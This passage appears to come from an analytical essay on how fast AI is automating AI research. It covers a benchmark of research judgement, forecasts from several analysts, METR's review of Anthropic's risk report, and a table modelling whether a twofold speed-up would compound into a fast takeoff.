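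Todd's evidence from *TasteVal* suggests that models are getting better at designing experiments towards a set goal. But a company deciding how to train its next base model has to stick with one choice for months, and it also has to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

Models did worse than human researchers on one test of judging which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5's answers matched the preferences of experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The test had only 92 pairs, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Still, the result fits METR's finding that models are better at pursuing a stated goal than at choosing one.

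### Forecasts of automated research

Observers disagree widely about how soon AI will do research without people. Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. By the calculation in the earlier table, that would require labour to be about 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast, whereas doubling the pace of progress would require it to be eight to ten times as fast. So METR's estimate surprised even some people who had long expected AI to accelerate research.

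Cotra thinks the assessment shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR also considers it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

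Mowshowitz relays Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, which has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and the research plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project has revised the dates it gave in *AI 2027* but, according to Naam, still projects a takeoff fairly soon. Naam, the most thorough of the doubters, thinks all such projections rely on benchmarks that exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

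METR describes current models more cautiously than most of these dates imply. It thought Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, though it wasn't certain, and as of October it knew of no major, high-impact training work that AI systems had carried out independently. But it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can't check whether METR looked for the shortages of computing power and judgment that sceptics expect.

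### What a twofold speed-up implies about takeoff

If progress stays at twice its old pace, what used to take four years takes two, and growth remains exponential. Cotra warns about the case in which the speed-up compounds, where simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the pace starts at today's doubled rate and doubles again after each stretch of progress that would have taken two years at the old pace. The first stretch then takes 12 months, the second takes 6, and the third takes 3.

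A single year at twice the old pace doesn't show which of these is happening. In the feedback model, software improves as total research effort to date grows. The table assumes this total used to double every year. The middle column shows the pace of progress if AI triples the rate of research once, with no further speed-up. The last column shows how much AI would have to speed up research by the end of each year to keep progress at twice the old pace.

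| Year | Pace after a one-off tripling | Speed-up needed to hold a twofold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 1.3 times | 8 times |
| 3 | 1.1 times | 16 times |

A one-off tripling doubles the pace for a year, then its effect largely fades as ideas get harder to find. The pace stays at twice the old rate only if AI's contribution keeps doubling every year. A fall towards 1.3 times the old rate in 2027 would therefore suggest that AI had given research a single boost. If the pace held at twice the old rate, and extra spending on research compute did not explain it, AI's help would still be growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Only a further rise in the pace, again without a surge in spending to explain it, would be direct evidence of the compounding that a fast takeoff requires.
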